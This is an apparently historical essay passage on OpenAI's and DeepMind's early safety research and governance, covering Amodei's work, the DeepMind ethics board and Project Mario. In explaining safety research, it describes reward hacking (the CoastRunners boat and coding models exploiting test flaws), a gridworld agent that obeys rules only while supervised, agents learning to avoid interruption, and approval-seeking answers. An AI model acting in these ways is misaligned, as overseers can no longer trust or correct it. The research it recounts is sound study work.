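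The comparison with Google was also less obvious than Altman made it. Legg and Hassabis still led DeepMind under Google's ownership. Legg had published his fears years before Altman did, and he and Hassabis had made an ethics and safety board a condition of the sale. Altman could reasonably have doubted that Google would respect the board, but he didn't make that argument to Musk, who hardly needed it. Musk wrote the following February that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world" philosophy. DeepMind's founders thought they were best placed to protect the world. Any group that trusts itself more than its rivals can argue that it should build AI first, and each group that acts on that argument gives the next a stronger reason to join the race.

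Some invented numbers show how much depends on the fourth premise. Suppose that Google, left alone, would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe with its first AGI, that a more careful newcomer would have a 5% chance, and that the two would be equally likely to finish first. If competition changes nothing else, the newcomer's entry cuts the risk to 7.5%, the average of the two. But if competition makes both laboratories hurry and raises each one's risk by half, the average becomes 11.25%, which is higher than the 10% from Google alone. With these numbers, entering the race helps only if the extra haste raises each laboratory's risk by less than a third.

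Defenders of the argument can answer that, whether or not it finishes first, a laboratory at the frontier can study safety on the most capable systems, hire people who would otherwise work for somebody less careful, and speak to governments with authority, as Altman hoped to do with his letter. These benefits depend on the laboratory using its position that way. Alexander, who knew people in the field, was unsure. His impression was that several careless teams were already speeding up, and he called OpenAI "an act of desperation", a risky attempt by Dr. Good to get far enough ahead to do some safety research.

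The emails of early 2016 suggest that the race with DeepMind affected OpenAI almost at once. On 19 February Musk asked his colleagues to give the company "a high sense of urgency" and to achieve something significant within six to nine months. Three days later he told Brockman to raise his pay offers, because DeepMind would beat them if they didn't have the best people in the world. In the released emails from these months, no founder asks whether competing with a well-funded rival might make DeepMind less careful too.

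## Amodei's safety research, 2016 to 2017

In his emails of early 2016, Musk wrote about DeepMind as a rival to beat. Dario Amodei, who joined OpenAI that July, treated DeepMind's safety researchers as colleagues, and within a year he and Legg had co-authored a paper. Legg and Altman had written about the dangers of AI, while Amodei ran experiments on small, harmless versions of them.

### Critic and adviser

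Amodei was thinking about AI risk before he had a job in AI. On 27 October 2013, as a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, he went to a meeting about the strategy of MIRI, the institute that Legg had praised under its old name. MIRI (2014) lists the other participants as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI, Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, and Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science at Stanford. Sixteen months later, Altman thanked Muehlhauser, Karnofsky and Amodei for comments on his drafts.

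Karnofsky, Amodei and Steinhardt came partly to complain about MIRI's strategy. Karnofsky opens the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, by saying that the three often told each other how bad the strategy looked. In another exchange, which survives in a copy reposted by a mailing-list member named Brent, Amodei suggests that people could always shut off an AI that only answers questions, and Yudkowsky replies that the AI might tell them the earth will perish if they do. MIRI edited and paraphrased the transcript, so its wording is not reliable. But it runs to 62 pages, and Amodei, a biophysicist with no stake in AI, probably would not have sat through the discussion unless the subject interested him.

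By August 2015 Amodei was working at Baidu, and he and Steinhardt were scientific advisers to the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation that grew out of GiveWell. GiveWell credits Amodei with suggesting that AI might destabilise relations between nuclear powers, for instance if one country expected another to automate the management of its military. He thought this might be one of the most serious and least studied risks of advanced AI, and one of the hardest to do anything about. The two advisers also proposed technical research on machines that learn goals instead of relying on hand-written ones, can tell when they are likely to be wrong, and still work when their surroundings change. GiveWell thought progress in these areas could reduce the risk of losing control of future AI systems. All three ideas reappeared the next year in Amodei's best-known early paper, which scarcely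 mentions loss of control.

Amodei was also tied to this circle through his employer's funding. In *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (Wiblin, 2017), an interview for the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Amodei named OpenAI's main donors as Musk, Altman and Dustin Moskovitz, who gave through his foundation, Good Ventures. Good Ventures also funded Open Philanthropy's grants, so Amodei had advised the people who helped Moskovitz decide where to give.

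### Concrete Problems in AI Safety

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a list of research problems, came out in June 2016, about a month before Amodei left Google for OpenAI. He and Chris Olah, the joint lead authors, worked at Google Brain, as did Dan Mané. Steinhardt was at Stanford, Paul Christiano at Berkeley and John Schulman at OpenAI. The six thanked Legg and Sutskever for detailed comments, and Karnofsky and Brockman for discussions. The Future of Life Institute's grant programme, which Musk had paid for, provided part of Christiano's funding.

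Amodei told Wiblin that he wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" for two reasons. He found existing work on AI safety too abstract to act on, and his work on speech recognition had shown him how unevenly neural networks perform. A system trained on 10,000 hours of American speech might transcribe Americans perfectly but fail badly on a British or Indian accent, without any sign that it was failing.

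Amodei and colleagues define an accident as unintended harmful behaviour caused by the poor design of an AI system. The definition covers harm of any size, from a broken vase to the end of humanity. It excludes deliberate misuse, and they also set aside privacy, fairness and security. They trace accidents to a wrong objective, an objective that is impractical to check often, or a system that has the right objective but learned from too little or unsuitable experience. Their running example is an imaginary office-cleaning robot that learns by reinforcement learning, trying actions and coming to favour the ones that earn reward.

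They call the first problem negative side effects. If the robot earns reward only for moving a box across a room, it will knock over a vase on the way whenever that is quicker. Its designer could subtract points for broken vases, but an office contains far too many things worth protecting for anyone to list. One remedy is to penalise every change to the room:

R′ = R − λ · d(s, s₀)

R is the reward for the task, s₀ is the state of the room at the start, and s is its present state. The function d measures the distance between the two states, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose the robot earns 10 points for delivering the box and loses 1 point for each second it moves. The direct route takes 3 seconds and breaks the vase, and a detour that avoids the vase takes 5 seconds. Without a penalty, the direct route scores 7 and the detour 5, so the robot breaks the vase. Let d be the number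 of objects that have changed, which is two on the direct route (the box and the vase) and one on the detour (the box). If λ is 4, the direct route scores 7 − 8 = −1 and the detour 5 − 4 = 1, so the robot goes round the vase. If λ is less than 2, the robot still breaks the vase, and if λ is more than 5, it scores best by not moving.

Amodei and colleagues call this version "very naive". If an office worker moves a chair, d rises by one, and with λ at 4 the robot gains 4 points, minus the time it takes, for putting the chair back. The robot would therefore resist changes that people make. The paper suggests instead comparing the room with how it would have looked if the robot had stood still, so that the robot loses no points when the worker moves the chair. But standing still can also do damage, for example if the robot stops while carrying something heavy.

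The second problem is reward hacking, which Altman had described on his blog, drawing on his student days. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess can close its eyes, and one rewarded for each mess it cleans up can make more messes. One proposed remedy is a trip wire, a tempting flaw that the designers deliberately leave in the reward system and watch, so they can stop the robot if it exploits the flaw. Amodei and his colleagues concede that a capable enough machine could recognise the trap and cheat somewhere else. They also point out that when a person controls the reward, a machine has an "incentive to coerce or harm them in order to get reward".

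Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI system when people cannot check everything it does. The cleaning robot should throw away sweet wrappers and set aside a stray phone, but the workers don't have time to answer a question about every object. Amodei and colleagues propose showing the robot its true reward on a small share of its attempts and letting it learn which easily observed signs, such as visible dirt, predict that reward.

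A robot that learns by trial and error also needs a way to experiment safely. It should try different ways of mopping but never put a wet mop into an electrical socket. Designers can rule out a few known disasters in advance, but a system in charge of a power grid could fail in too many ways for that to work. The remedy is to let the machine experiment freely only where it can recover from its worst mistake, as when a drone tries out manoeuvres high above the ground.

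The last problem, distributional shift, arises when a system faces conditions unlike those it was trained in. Behavior the robot learned in an office might be dangerous on a factory floor, and the robot might continue it with full confidence. Training in many different settings helps, as it had in speech recognition. The system should also estimate when its training is inadequate for a situation and ask a person, but the existing methods for this were weak.

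### How the paper treats superintelligence

The introduction to "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" cites Bostrom's book on superintelligence, but Amodei and his colleagues write that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents", and that doing so can lead to imprecise speculation. They say AI will probably be overwhelmingly beneficial. In the conclusion, they call the risk of larger accidents "more difficult to gauge" but think it prudent to develop a principled approach to safety.

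The paper by itself is evidence that Amodei cared about accidents, but a researcher who thought extinction was nonsense could have agreed with all of it. It also gives a reason for safety work that any company would accept, because small accidents could make the public lose trust in automated systems. GiveWell had guessed in 2015 that visible safety work by computer scientists would lower the perceived need for regulation. That would have given a laboratory that wanted governments to leave it alone another reason to support such research.

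Amodei's later account makes the omission look deliberate. He told Wiblin that most machine-learning researchers thought AI safety was about machines rising up, and that he wanted research that did not feed those fears but could still point towards AGI. He meant each problem to have a mild version that people could study immediately and a severe one that might matter later. For example, a robot in an unfamiliar office is the mild version of an AGI that trained in a simulation and then has to act in the real world. He gave this explanation a year after the paper, when he was recruiting for a safety team. But the GiveWell overview supports it, because it had linked much the same research to loss of control ten months before the paper appeared.

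*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) makes a different criticism. It compares three of Amodei and colleagues' five problems with real cases to find what their framework misses. The framework sorts accidents by the stage of technical design at which something went wrong, so it leaves out an executive's decision to sell a system before it is ready, which is the kind of failure one would expect from a company under commercial pressure.

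### The boat race

In December 2016 Amodei and his colleague Jack Clark described a real case of reward hacking in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild*. OpenAI was training programs to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game. Human players try to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course and none for progress. The researchers assumed that a high score would mean a good race.

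The program found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly hit three targets just as they reappeared. Although its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players, and the score was its only measure of how well it was playing. DeepMind (2020) described the points as a shaping reward, meaning one given for steps along the way to guide a learner towards a goal. Such a reward can change which strategy is best.

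The example involves one program in one game, and the post reports no controlled comparison. It is useful because nobody set out to produce the behaviour. OpenAI had included the game in an ordinary test of racing skill, and the reward had looked reasonable to people who knew the subject well. This supports Altman's premise that designers cannot reliably predict what a program will do with a simple goal. It does not show whether a far more capable system would do serious harm, and Amodei and Clark did not claim that it did. They wrote that such behaviour was harmless in a video game but that poor stand-ins for what people want could sometimes lead to dangerous actions.

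A year later, DeepMind researchers including Legg tested the problem more systematically in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), using a set of tiny grid-shaped worlds. Some of these worlds give the program a visible reward and also keep a separate score, hidden from the program, for what the designers wanted. Two standard learning programs became good at earning the visible reward but did badly on the separate score. The researchers expected this because neither program had any means of dealing with the difference. Reward hacking persists in the models of 2026, for instance when a coding model passes a test by exploiting a flaw in it instead of writing a program that works.

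### Learning from human preferences

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) tested whether a machine could learn a reward from people's judgements when they cannot write down a good one. It was a joint project of two rival laboratories, OpenAI, where Christiano, Amodei and Tom Brown worked, and DeepMind, where Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Legg worked.

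The program starts by acting at random. From time to time it shows a person two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and the person picks the better one, calls them equal or declines to compare them. A second neural network, the reward predictor, learns to assign rewards that would explain these choices. The program trains to maximise the predicted reward, and new clips of its improved behaviour go back to the person. The predictor treats a choice as a matter of probability:

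P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the total rewards the model predicts for the two clips. If it predicts 3 for the first and 1 for the second, the predicted chance that a person chooses the first is about 88 percent. If people keep choosing the second, training raises its predicted reward relative to the first. To allow for mistakes, the researchers also assumed that people answer at random 10 percent of the time.

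They first tested the method on tasks that had a known reward, which they hid from the program. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 human comparisons were enough to nearly match a program trained on the real reward. Seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons the program learned a good deal on most of them, but it often did worse than one trained on the real reward, and in Q*bert it never got past the first level. The people making the comparisons were mostly contractors, who got a one- or two-sentence description of each task and needed between 30 minutes and five hours. Each result with human judges comes from a single run, so the games can be compared only roughly.

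The method is most useful when no reward function exists. Nobody knew how to write one for a backflip, but a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips in less than an hour from 900 comparisons, which in this case the researchers made themselves.

When Christiano and colleagues collected all the human comparisons at the start of training, the program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and it kept the ball going back and forth endlessly. It was exploiting flaws in the learned reward. They concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the program learns. The finding is relevant to overseeing AI systems, though it comes from very simple games.

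The paper presents the method as a response to concerns about machines whose objectives differ from human values, and cites Bostrom. It also presents the method as a step towards practical applications, and reports that about 5,000 comparisons cost $36 at the American minimum wage and the computing cost $25. Amodei told Wiblin that the approach was meant for goals too complicated to program, such as holding a conversation or being a good personal assistant.

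OpenAI later applied the method to language models. People rank several answers to the same question, a reward predictor learns from the rankings, and the language model is trained to write answers that the predictor scores highly. OpenAI used this procedure, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, to make ChatGPT, and its competitors adopted it too. Amodei and Legg had helped to develop the technique as safety research, and it became central to commercial chatbots. It still has its original weakness, since a model trained on people's approval may learn to give answers they like instead of true ones.

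At the time of the 2017 work, ChatGPT was more than five years away and OpenAI was a nonprofit that lived on donations, which weighs against the criticism that the work was product development under another name. Amodei was also open about wanting safety research to have ordinary practical uses. According to *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), the blogger Jeff Kaufman's summary of a talk with him, he thought such work should be worth doing even for someone who ignored the long term, because practical results keep researchers honest. He also thought industry would do too little of it, since its benefits are greater in the long run. The method's later success doesn't show that his concern was insincere, but it does show that this kind of safety research required no sacrifice from a laboratory that hoped to sell AI.

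Amodei gave up little to work on safety. The research took more time than Altman's blog posts did, and he could have stayed in speech recognition, where he had helped lead a celebrated project. But he told Wiblin that he would rather open a new field than join 200 people in an existing one, and that safety researchers could easily move to well-paid commercial jobs because machine-learning skills were in such demand. By November 2017, when he appeared on TWIML AI's *AI Robustness and Safety with Dario Amodei* (2017), he was leading OpenAI's safety research.

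### Catastrophe in his own words

Amodei's explicit views on catastrophe come mainly from two conversations in July 2017. According to Kaufman's summary, he thought AGI could be dangerous if it arrived before people had much experience giving machines complex goals. Research had concentrated on prediction and action, because goals such as winning at Go are easy to state. There would probably be time to catch up if AGI needed many new discoveries, but the risk would be much higher if it needed only existing methods on a much larger scale. By 2020 Amodei was directing research at OpenAI that tested how far larger scale alone could take language models, so he was helping to bring about the case he had considered more dangerous.

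According to Wiblin's transcript, Amodei said that "an AGI could destroy humanity" was the extreme end of a range of possible accidents, and that he could see no reason in principle why it couldn't happen if the machine was powerful enough and people handled safety badly enough. He called this a "tail risk" that people should take seriously, but rejected the view, which he associated with MIRI, that it was the likely or default outcome. He also worried that a disturbed individual, an organisation or a state might use a safe AGI for bad ends.

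Amodei thought there was perhaps a better than even chance that, as AGI came closer, it would become clear how to make it safe. Asked whether that would mean the risk had been overblown, he compared his work to installing a fire alarm, which is sensible even if the only smoke ever comes from a barbecue.

These claims are milder than those of Legg, who had called AI his greatest worry for the century, and Altman, who had written that a good outcome was not the default. Amodei's restraint is more telling because 80,000 Hours encourages people to work on AI risk, and its listeners would have welcomed a darker forecast. Ng's account of people who grow more alarmist because alarm wins them praise does not fit Amodei, who told these listeners that things would probably turn out fine. But restraint may also have helped him recruit. He was hiring, and he said he lacked strong machine-learning researchers,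 not people who cared about safety. Gloomy predictions might have put the researchers off.

In 2017 Amodei told Wiblin that he was not trying to delay AI and that his work might even speed it up a little. He said OpenAI's general view was that safety researchers have to be at the forefront of AI. Three or four of its roughly 55 staff were working on safety. A couple of years earlier he had often argued that it would be good to build AGI while the world was relatively peaceful, but by 2017 he was no longer sure it was peaceful enough.

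Amodei was more worried about competition than the founders seem to have been in their 2016 emails. He said he had pursued the joint work with DeepMind partly to get the two organisations used to cooperating, and that he and some of DeepMind's founders had known each other for a while. He hoped friendships between laboratories would make conflict less likely, but admitted that this might be hard to extend to the many companies and governments that would join in later.

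In the same interview Amodei said, "I've no interest in getting rich from AGI." He gave up nothing by saying so, because OpenAI was a nonprofit and had no shares to offer him. His reason was that AGI would change the meaning of money, which doesn't apply to wealth made before AGI arrives. He also said he wanted to stay at OpenAI until somebody built AGI, but he left at the end of 2020. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic*, Anthropic, which he then founded with his sister, planned to do research first and create commercial value "down the road".

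## What became of DeepMind's ethics board, 2015 to 2021

When Google bought DeepMind, it agreed that an ethics and safety board would oversee any AGI that DeepMind built. DeepMind's founders spent about six years, mostly out of public view, trying to hold Google to that promise and give the oversight real power, but gave up in 2021.

### The meeting at SpaceX

The board first met on 14 August 2015, more than eighteen months after Google bought DeepMind. According to the New York Times investigation, it met in a conference room just outside Musk's office at SpaceX. *The control key* (2023) reports that Musk had invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor its work. The sale ended his say as a shareholder, but the board gave him another way to monitor the company.

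Page also attended. He and Musk had stopped speaking soon after their quarrel the month before, when Page called Musk a "specieist". Both now sat on a board that was supposed to agree on how to handle AGI.

Musk also had a conflict of interest. Seven weeks earlier he had answered "Agree on all" to Altman's plan for a rival laboratory. He testified at the 2026 trial that OpenAI exists because Page called him a specieist, according to Fortune (2026), but his emails show that he had accepted the plan before the party. A safety board needs frank reports on the laboratory's progress, and DeepMind could not safely give them to a man who was about to compete with it. Musk and Altman announced OpenAI four months after the meeting. The Times investigation describes no second meeting of the board.

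The founders may have been sincere, but the failure shows that promising a board means little without rules about who may sit on it and what happens when a member has a conflicting interest.

### What DeepMind told the public

In public the founders were playing down the danger. A few weeks before the SpaceX meeting, Suleyman told a London audience that existential risk had become "a real distraction from the core ethics and safety issues". *Google on Artificial-Intelligence Panic* (Mizroch, 2015) also reports that he compared AI to washing machines and tractors, tools that people control and limit. Four years earlier, his co-founder Legg had called AI the century's greatest risk. The two may have disagreed. Suleyman cared more about misuse and inequality, and he may have meant what he said.

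Mizroch asked why Google was keeping the board's membership secret. Suleyman replied that he had asked Page the same question and "completely" agreed with it, but that "fundamentally we remain a corporation". He promised to make the board public "in due course". In November Hassabis announced that leading AI researchers would meet to discuss ethics in New York early the next year, according to Android Authority.

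In January 2016 DeepMind announced that its program AlphaGo had beaten a strong human player at Go. At the press conference, a Guardian reporter asked Hassabis about the ethics board. He said it had convened and was "progressing very well", but that it was internal and its discussions were confidential. He added that its purpose for the moment was to educate its members, and that nothing major enough to announce had happened. His description was generous, since the board had first met five months earlier and Musk, who hosted that meeting, had since launched a competitor.

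Hassabis's answer made the board sound like a discussion group, but *1843* magazine later described a contract under which the board would control DeepMind's core AGI technology. Both accounts could be accurate, because a board with power only over AGI would have nothing to control until someone built it.

A profile that spring, *How Google Plans to Solve Artificial Intelligence* (2016), said the board consisted of philosophers, lawyers and businesspeople, and that Hassabis expected to disclose the members' names "shortly". He also said he was working on an external board that several companies would share. He noted with satisfaction that Hawking had stopped warning about extinction since they met. He thought DeepMind's engineers did not yet need ethics advice when they planned experiments.

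A year later The Guardian reported that it had asked DeepMind and Google about the board many times since the sale, and that the only on-the-record answer was the one Hassabis gave in January 2016. DeepMind would not say who sat on the board or confirm that it had formally met. A spokesperson said that outside experts needed a lot of time to learn the state of the field. Bostrom defended the delay, saying that a board concerned with the long term should be done well rather than quickly, and that he could not think of another small company that had set up such a check on its buyer. In April 2019 The Verge wrote that DeepMind had still never revealed who was on the board or what it did.

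This secrecy does not fit well with the charge that founders talk up catastrophe for gain. That charge would lead us to expect loud warnings from DeepMind after 2014, but the company gave reassurance. Its owner, Google, had good reason to prefer reassurance, because warnings might have frightened the public that bought its services. Legg may also have had a sincere reason for keeping quiet, since he had written in 2011 that alarm could set off an arms race. The public statements of these years are therefore weak evidence of what the founders feared, and their private negotiations are a better guide.

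Suleyman set up one oversight body that did work in the open, an independent panel for DeepMind's work with British hospitals. Its members included the editor of the medical journal The Lancet. The panel first met in June 2016, and Suleyman promised that its members would be unpaid and free to speak publicly. The magazine 1843 reported that one of them, Mike Bracken, resigned in December 2017 because he thought the panel was closer to window-dressing than to oversight. According to several people familiar with the episode, he had asked Suleyman for the powers of a non-executive director and Suleyman had scoffed. DeepMind said it had "no recollection" of this, and the panel's chair, Julian Huppert, thought members' freedom to speak made the arrangement more radical than Bracken thought.

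In November 2018 Google announced its own health division and, five days later, that DeepMind's health unit would join it. The partner hospitals got three days' notice. Suleyman had written in 2016 that patient data would never be linked to Google's products. DeepMind responded that it had not yet transferred any contracts and would not do so without the hospitals' consent. The panel had no vote on the transfer, although the founders wanted an AGI board to be able to block decisions of this kind.

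### Project Mario

From 2015 the founders looked for something stronger than the board that had met at SpaceX. Their attempt, known as Project Mario, aimed to make DeepMind semi-independent of Google. Mallaby's biography gives the fullest account of it. A new board would govern DeepMind, with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet (the parent company Google created in 2015) and three from outside.

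A majority on the nine-member board would have taken five votes. To decide how an AGI was used over the other side's objections, Alphabet's three members or DeepMind's three would have needed the votes of two outsiders, who worked for neither company. If *1843*'s anonymous source was right that all three founders sat on the earlier board, this design was better, because the founders would have accepted that outsiders might overrule them. Much would still have depended on who picked the outsiders.

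By 2016 the two sides had a term sheet, a short document that sets out the main points of a deal before lawyers write the contract. That November Google reversed its position. *DeepMind's work in 2016*, the founders' annual review (Hassabis, Suleyman and Legg, 2017), appeared a few weeks later. In it they mentioned a "big year" of progress and wrote that DeepMind remained "a long way" from anything they would call intelligence. The review gave little hint of their recent dispute over ownership.

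The founders then made a plan to raise $5 billion and leave. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and early OpenAI donor, pledged $1 billion, which suggests that the plan was more than a bluff, though Suleyman has admitted to bluffing about backers during the sale in 2013. They needed so much because DeepMind was losing money. It lost £282 million in 2017, even after billing other Alphabet companies £54 million for its services, and £477 million (about $660 million) in 2019. At the 2019 rate, $5 billion would have lasted between seven and eight years, but an independent DeepMind would also have lost its sister companies' business and had to pay market prices for computing.

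The founders also proposed that DeepMind become a "global interest company", which would put the world's interest before its shareholders'. Google did not accept that either.

The press learned of the dispute only after it had ended. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Hassabis had told his staff on a video call in April that the talks were over; Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021) reproduces the passage. The founders had wanted, among other things, a legal structure like those nonprofits use, because they thought no single company should control powerful AI. The Verge's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* adds that Google thought this made no sense given how much it had spent on DeepMind.

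The nonprofit-style structure in the 2021 press reports looks like the global interest company in Mallaby's account. In the press reports, DeepMind asked for more autonomy and Google refused, but in Mallaby's account Google negotiated terms before withdrawing, and the founders looked for the money to leave. DeepMind told The Verge that it had "explored different structures within the Alphabet group", which is true but omits the plan to leave the group.

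The Journal's sources were people familiar with the plans, who spoke while DeepMind still had to work with Google. Mallaby interviewed Hassabis at length for the biography, and Hassabis had an interest in being remembered as having fought. The 2021 reports, published five years before the biography, confirm the talks, the proposed structure and the reasoning about control. The evidence for the $5 billion plan comes mainly from the biography.

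Google's Advanced Technology Review Council, made up mostly of senior Google executives, would now review DeepMind's work. According to Fudzilla, its members included Suleyman, who had moved from DeepMind to Google the year before. The Verge noted that The Wall Street Journal did not mention the ethics board promised in 2014, so it is unclear whether anyone formally abolished it. In practice, Google now reviewed the work of its own subsidiary, which DeepMind's founders had tried to prevent since 2013.

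### What the founders wanted from independence

The attempt lasted years and put the founders' position at some risk, because they were threatening the company that paid for their research and owned everything they had made. They could also have lost money, since part of their payment for DeepMind depended on their staying for a set period. A source close to the company told *1843* in 2019 that Alphabet had extended that period by two years. None of this was visible to customers or voters, so it cannot have been for show. People who only wanted to sound responsible could have stopped in 2014, after the press reported the promise of a board.

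But it was also a fight for control, and almost any founder who has sold a company would like to regain some. The plan would have given Hassabis a laboratory with billions in funding and legal protection from its former owner. An independent laboratory would also need income, so the founders had a reason to look for revenue unrelated to safety. DeepMind staff worked on a project to apply AI to financial trading, which reached exploratory talks with BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, before it disbanded. Some staff were surprised that Hassabis did not make it a priority. Trading income could have let the laboratory be more cautious, since it would not have needed to hurry a product to market, but it would also have enriched whoever owned DeepMind.

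Leaving Google might not have made the world safer. Google would have kept its other AI group, Google Brain. If DeepMind had left with its best researchers, Google would have had to rebuild, and the race would have gained another well-funded competitor. The founders' first plan, a board of nine inside Alphabet, would have avoided this problem, so it was better for safety. The plan to leave makes most sense as a threat to get the first plan back, or as the choice of people who trusted themselves far more than they trusted Google.

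Hassabis and Legg stayed after they lost. They may have thought, reasonably, that having a safety-minded person inside Google was better than having none. They also kept the computers, the colleagues and the salaries. Helping Google build AGI would be hard to defend if they believed that Google's control of it was likely to end in disaster, so they presumably thought that the danger was smaller or that their own influence was greater.

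### Safety research without a board

DeepMind carried out part of what it had discussed by opening a research unit, DeepMind Ethics & Society, in October 2017. The unit studied subjects such as fairness, AI's economic effects and how to manage its risks, and Bostrom was among its outside advisers. It could publish and commission research, but it had no authority over what DeepMind or Google did with their AI systems.

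Legg led the technical work on safety. His researchers asked whether anybody could make a powerful machine do what they wanted, whereas a board decides who may use it. In 2016 Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Bostrom's institute in Oxford published *Safely Interruptible Agents*, the research behind the "big red button". The paper describes a robot that can either sort boxes indoors or carry boxes in from outside, which is worth more. When it rains, a person stops the robot and brings it in.

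Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the robot earns 10 points for a day of carrying outdoors and 6 for a day of sorting indoors, and that it rains on half of all days. If people stop it from carrying when it rains and it earns nothing on those days, carrying brings in 5 points on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors. Its designers wanted it outside in dry weather, but it has learned to avoid the situation in which people interrupt it, and a more capable machine might find other ways to avoid interruption. Orseau and Armstrong's remedy is to have the program learn as if each interruption were the last. They proved that one standard method, Q-learning, already does this, because it values an action by the best that could follow it, regardless of what the program was made to do next. The proof covers programs that learn by trial and error, but not ones that understand what the button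 is for and plan around it.

One of the worlds in *AI Safety Gridworlds* tests whether a program follows a rule when no supervisor is present. The program crosses a small grid to reach a goal worth 50 points, losing one point for each step, and is forbidden to take a shortcut. In half of the rounds a supervisor is present, and the program loses 30 points if it takes the shortcut. In the other half there is no penalty. The program can see whether the supervisor is there. The researchers also keep a separate score, hidden from the program, that deducts 30 points whenever it takes the shortcut, because they want it to stay off the shortcut in both cases.

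If the shortcut saves, say, four steps, a program that uses it under supervision gains 4 points and loses 30, while one that uses it unobserved gains 4 with no penalty. The program that earns the most reward is therefore the one that obeys only while it is being watched. It learns to do this because the reward differs between the two situations, not because anyone gave it a wish to deceive. The grid is tiny and proves nothing about AGI, but an ethics board that judged a system by watching it perform would face the same difficulty. That is a reason to think the founders needed both the board and the research.

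In 2018 Legg and five colleagues, including Jan Leike, published *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, which set out a longer programme. It builds on the method of learning rewards from human judgements, which Legg and Amodei had worked on, and extends it to tasks that are too hard for people to judge alone. For example, few people can tell at a glance whether a computer chip designed by an AI is good. The paper proposes first training simpler assistants from human judgements, one to estimate how hot the chip will run and another to look for security holes. A person would then judge the design with the assistants' help. The paper discusses the weak point of this approach, which is that errors in the assistants may add up.

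DeepMind spent money on this research and kept good people on it for several years, which it would not have done if it thought the risk imaginary. But the research cost DeepMind no sales and contained nothing Google would object to. Legg was able to do the safety work he had recommended in 2009, alongside the work on capabilities, while the harder demand, for a check on DeepMind's owner, was not met.

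### The ban on military use

The other promise of 2014 lasted longer. *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* (Turner, 2026) quotes Hassabis describing it as a rule that no DeepMind technology would serve "military or intelligence purposes". Alex Turner, who worked on safety at DeepMind and resigned in June 2026, wrote as an opponent of the deal, but most of the dates in his account are public.

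In 2018, after its staff revolted over Project Maven, a defence contract, Google adopted a set of AI principles. It promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons whose main purpose is to injure people, or for surveillance that violates international norms. Hassabis also signed a public pledge that year not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, which select and kill people without a human decision. Both texts prohibited less than the 2014 rule, although their wider reach makes them look like a victory for DeepMind's founders. An army could use AI for planning, logistics or intelligence analysis without breaking either, all of which the 2014 rule would have forbidden.

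Alba and Love (2023) reported in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* that Google had merged DeepMind with Google Brain to catch up in AI. The merger came in April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, and DeepMind's technology was no longer separate from Google's other AI work. The merged laboratory, which Hassabis leads, makes Gemini, the family of models that Google sells, so a ban on military use of DeepMind's work would now have covered Google's main AI product.

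On 4 February 2025 Google revised its principles and removed the passages on weapons and surveillance. Hassabis, who co-wrote the announcement, said in an interview afterwards that "nothing's changed about our principles". Turner, who objected on an internal channel, thinks this contradicts the announcement. Hassabis may have meant that Google still weighed harm against benefit in each case, but Google can make that judgement differently next year, whereas the old text was a rule.

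In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 580 employees signed a letter against the deal, and that OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon signed similar deals. When Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk and told the military to stop using its products.

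Turner had written a 25-page proposal with contract language that would have limited how the Pentagon could use the models. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff. More junior colleagues reviewed it, but the senior staff never replied to Turner. Turner argues that anyone who signed the 2018 pledge has to explain why staying is consistent with it, say that they no longer hold it, or resign. He admits that Hassabis's presence may have averted something worse, but says Google's terms were close to the weakest he had thought possible.

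His own remedy is binding contracts and review bodies that nobody can quietly dissolve. DeepMind's founders had tried that when they sold the company to Google. Better drafting might not have fixed the flaw in their contract, because Google became DeepMind's sole shareholder after the sale, and a subsidiary is in a poor position to sue its owner.

### A seat at the table

Hassabis has since told Mallaby that he at first "wanted to ensure safety in a way that would be trustless", with rules that hold even if no party trusts the others. He later stopped looking for such guarantees and put his energy into "creating real trust" with Google's leaders, and into being in a position to help decide what to do when a safety issue came up.

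This judgement on Project Mario candidly concedes that the approach he had pursued for years did not work. It also presents a defeat as a choice, since he gave up on rules after Google had refused them. Saying that he came to prefer trust is kinder to him than saying he had no other option left. His change of mind may still be sincere, because he had seen a formal board fail at its first meeting while his own standing inside Google grew.

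Trust of this kind lasts only while the person who holds it keeps his position. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported that Hassabis gave up the post of chief executive in August 2026 and became DeepMind's chairman. Google named no new chief executive. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who works in California, took over daily management of the lab and reports directly to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Google says that DeepMind keeps its research autonomy and that Hassabis has an expanded role in science and long-term strategy. Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the lab is losing some of its independence, and one called the change a "small step" in a trend that had been going on for some time.

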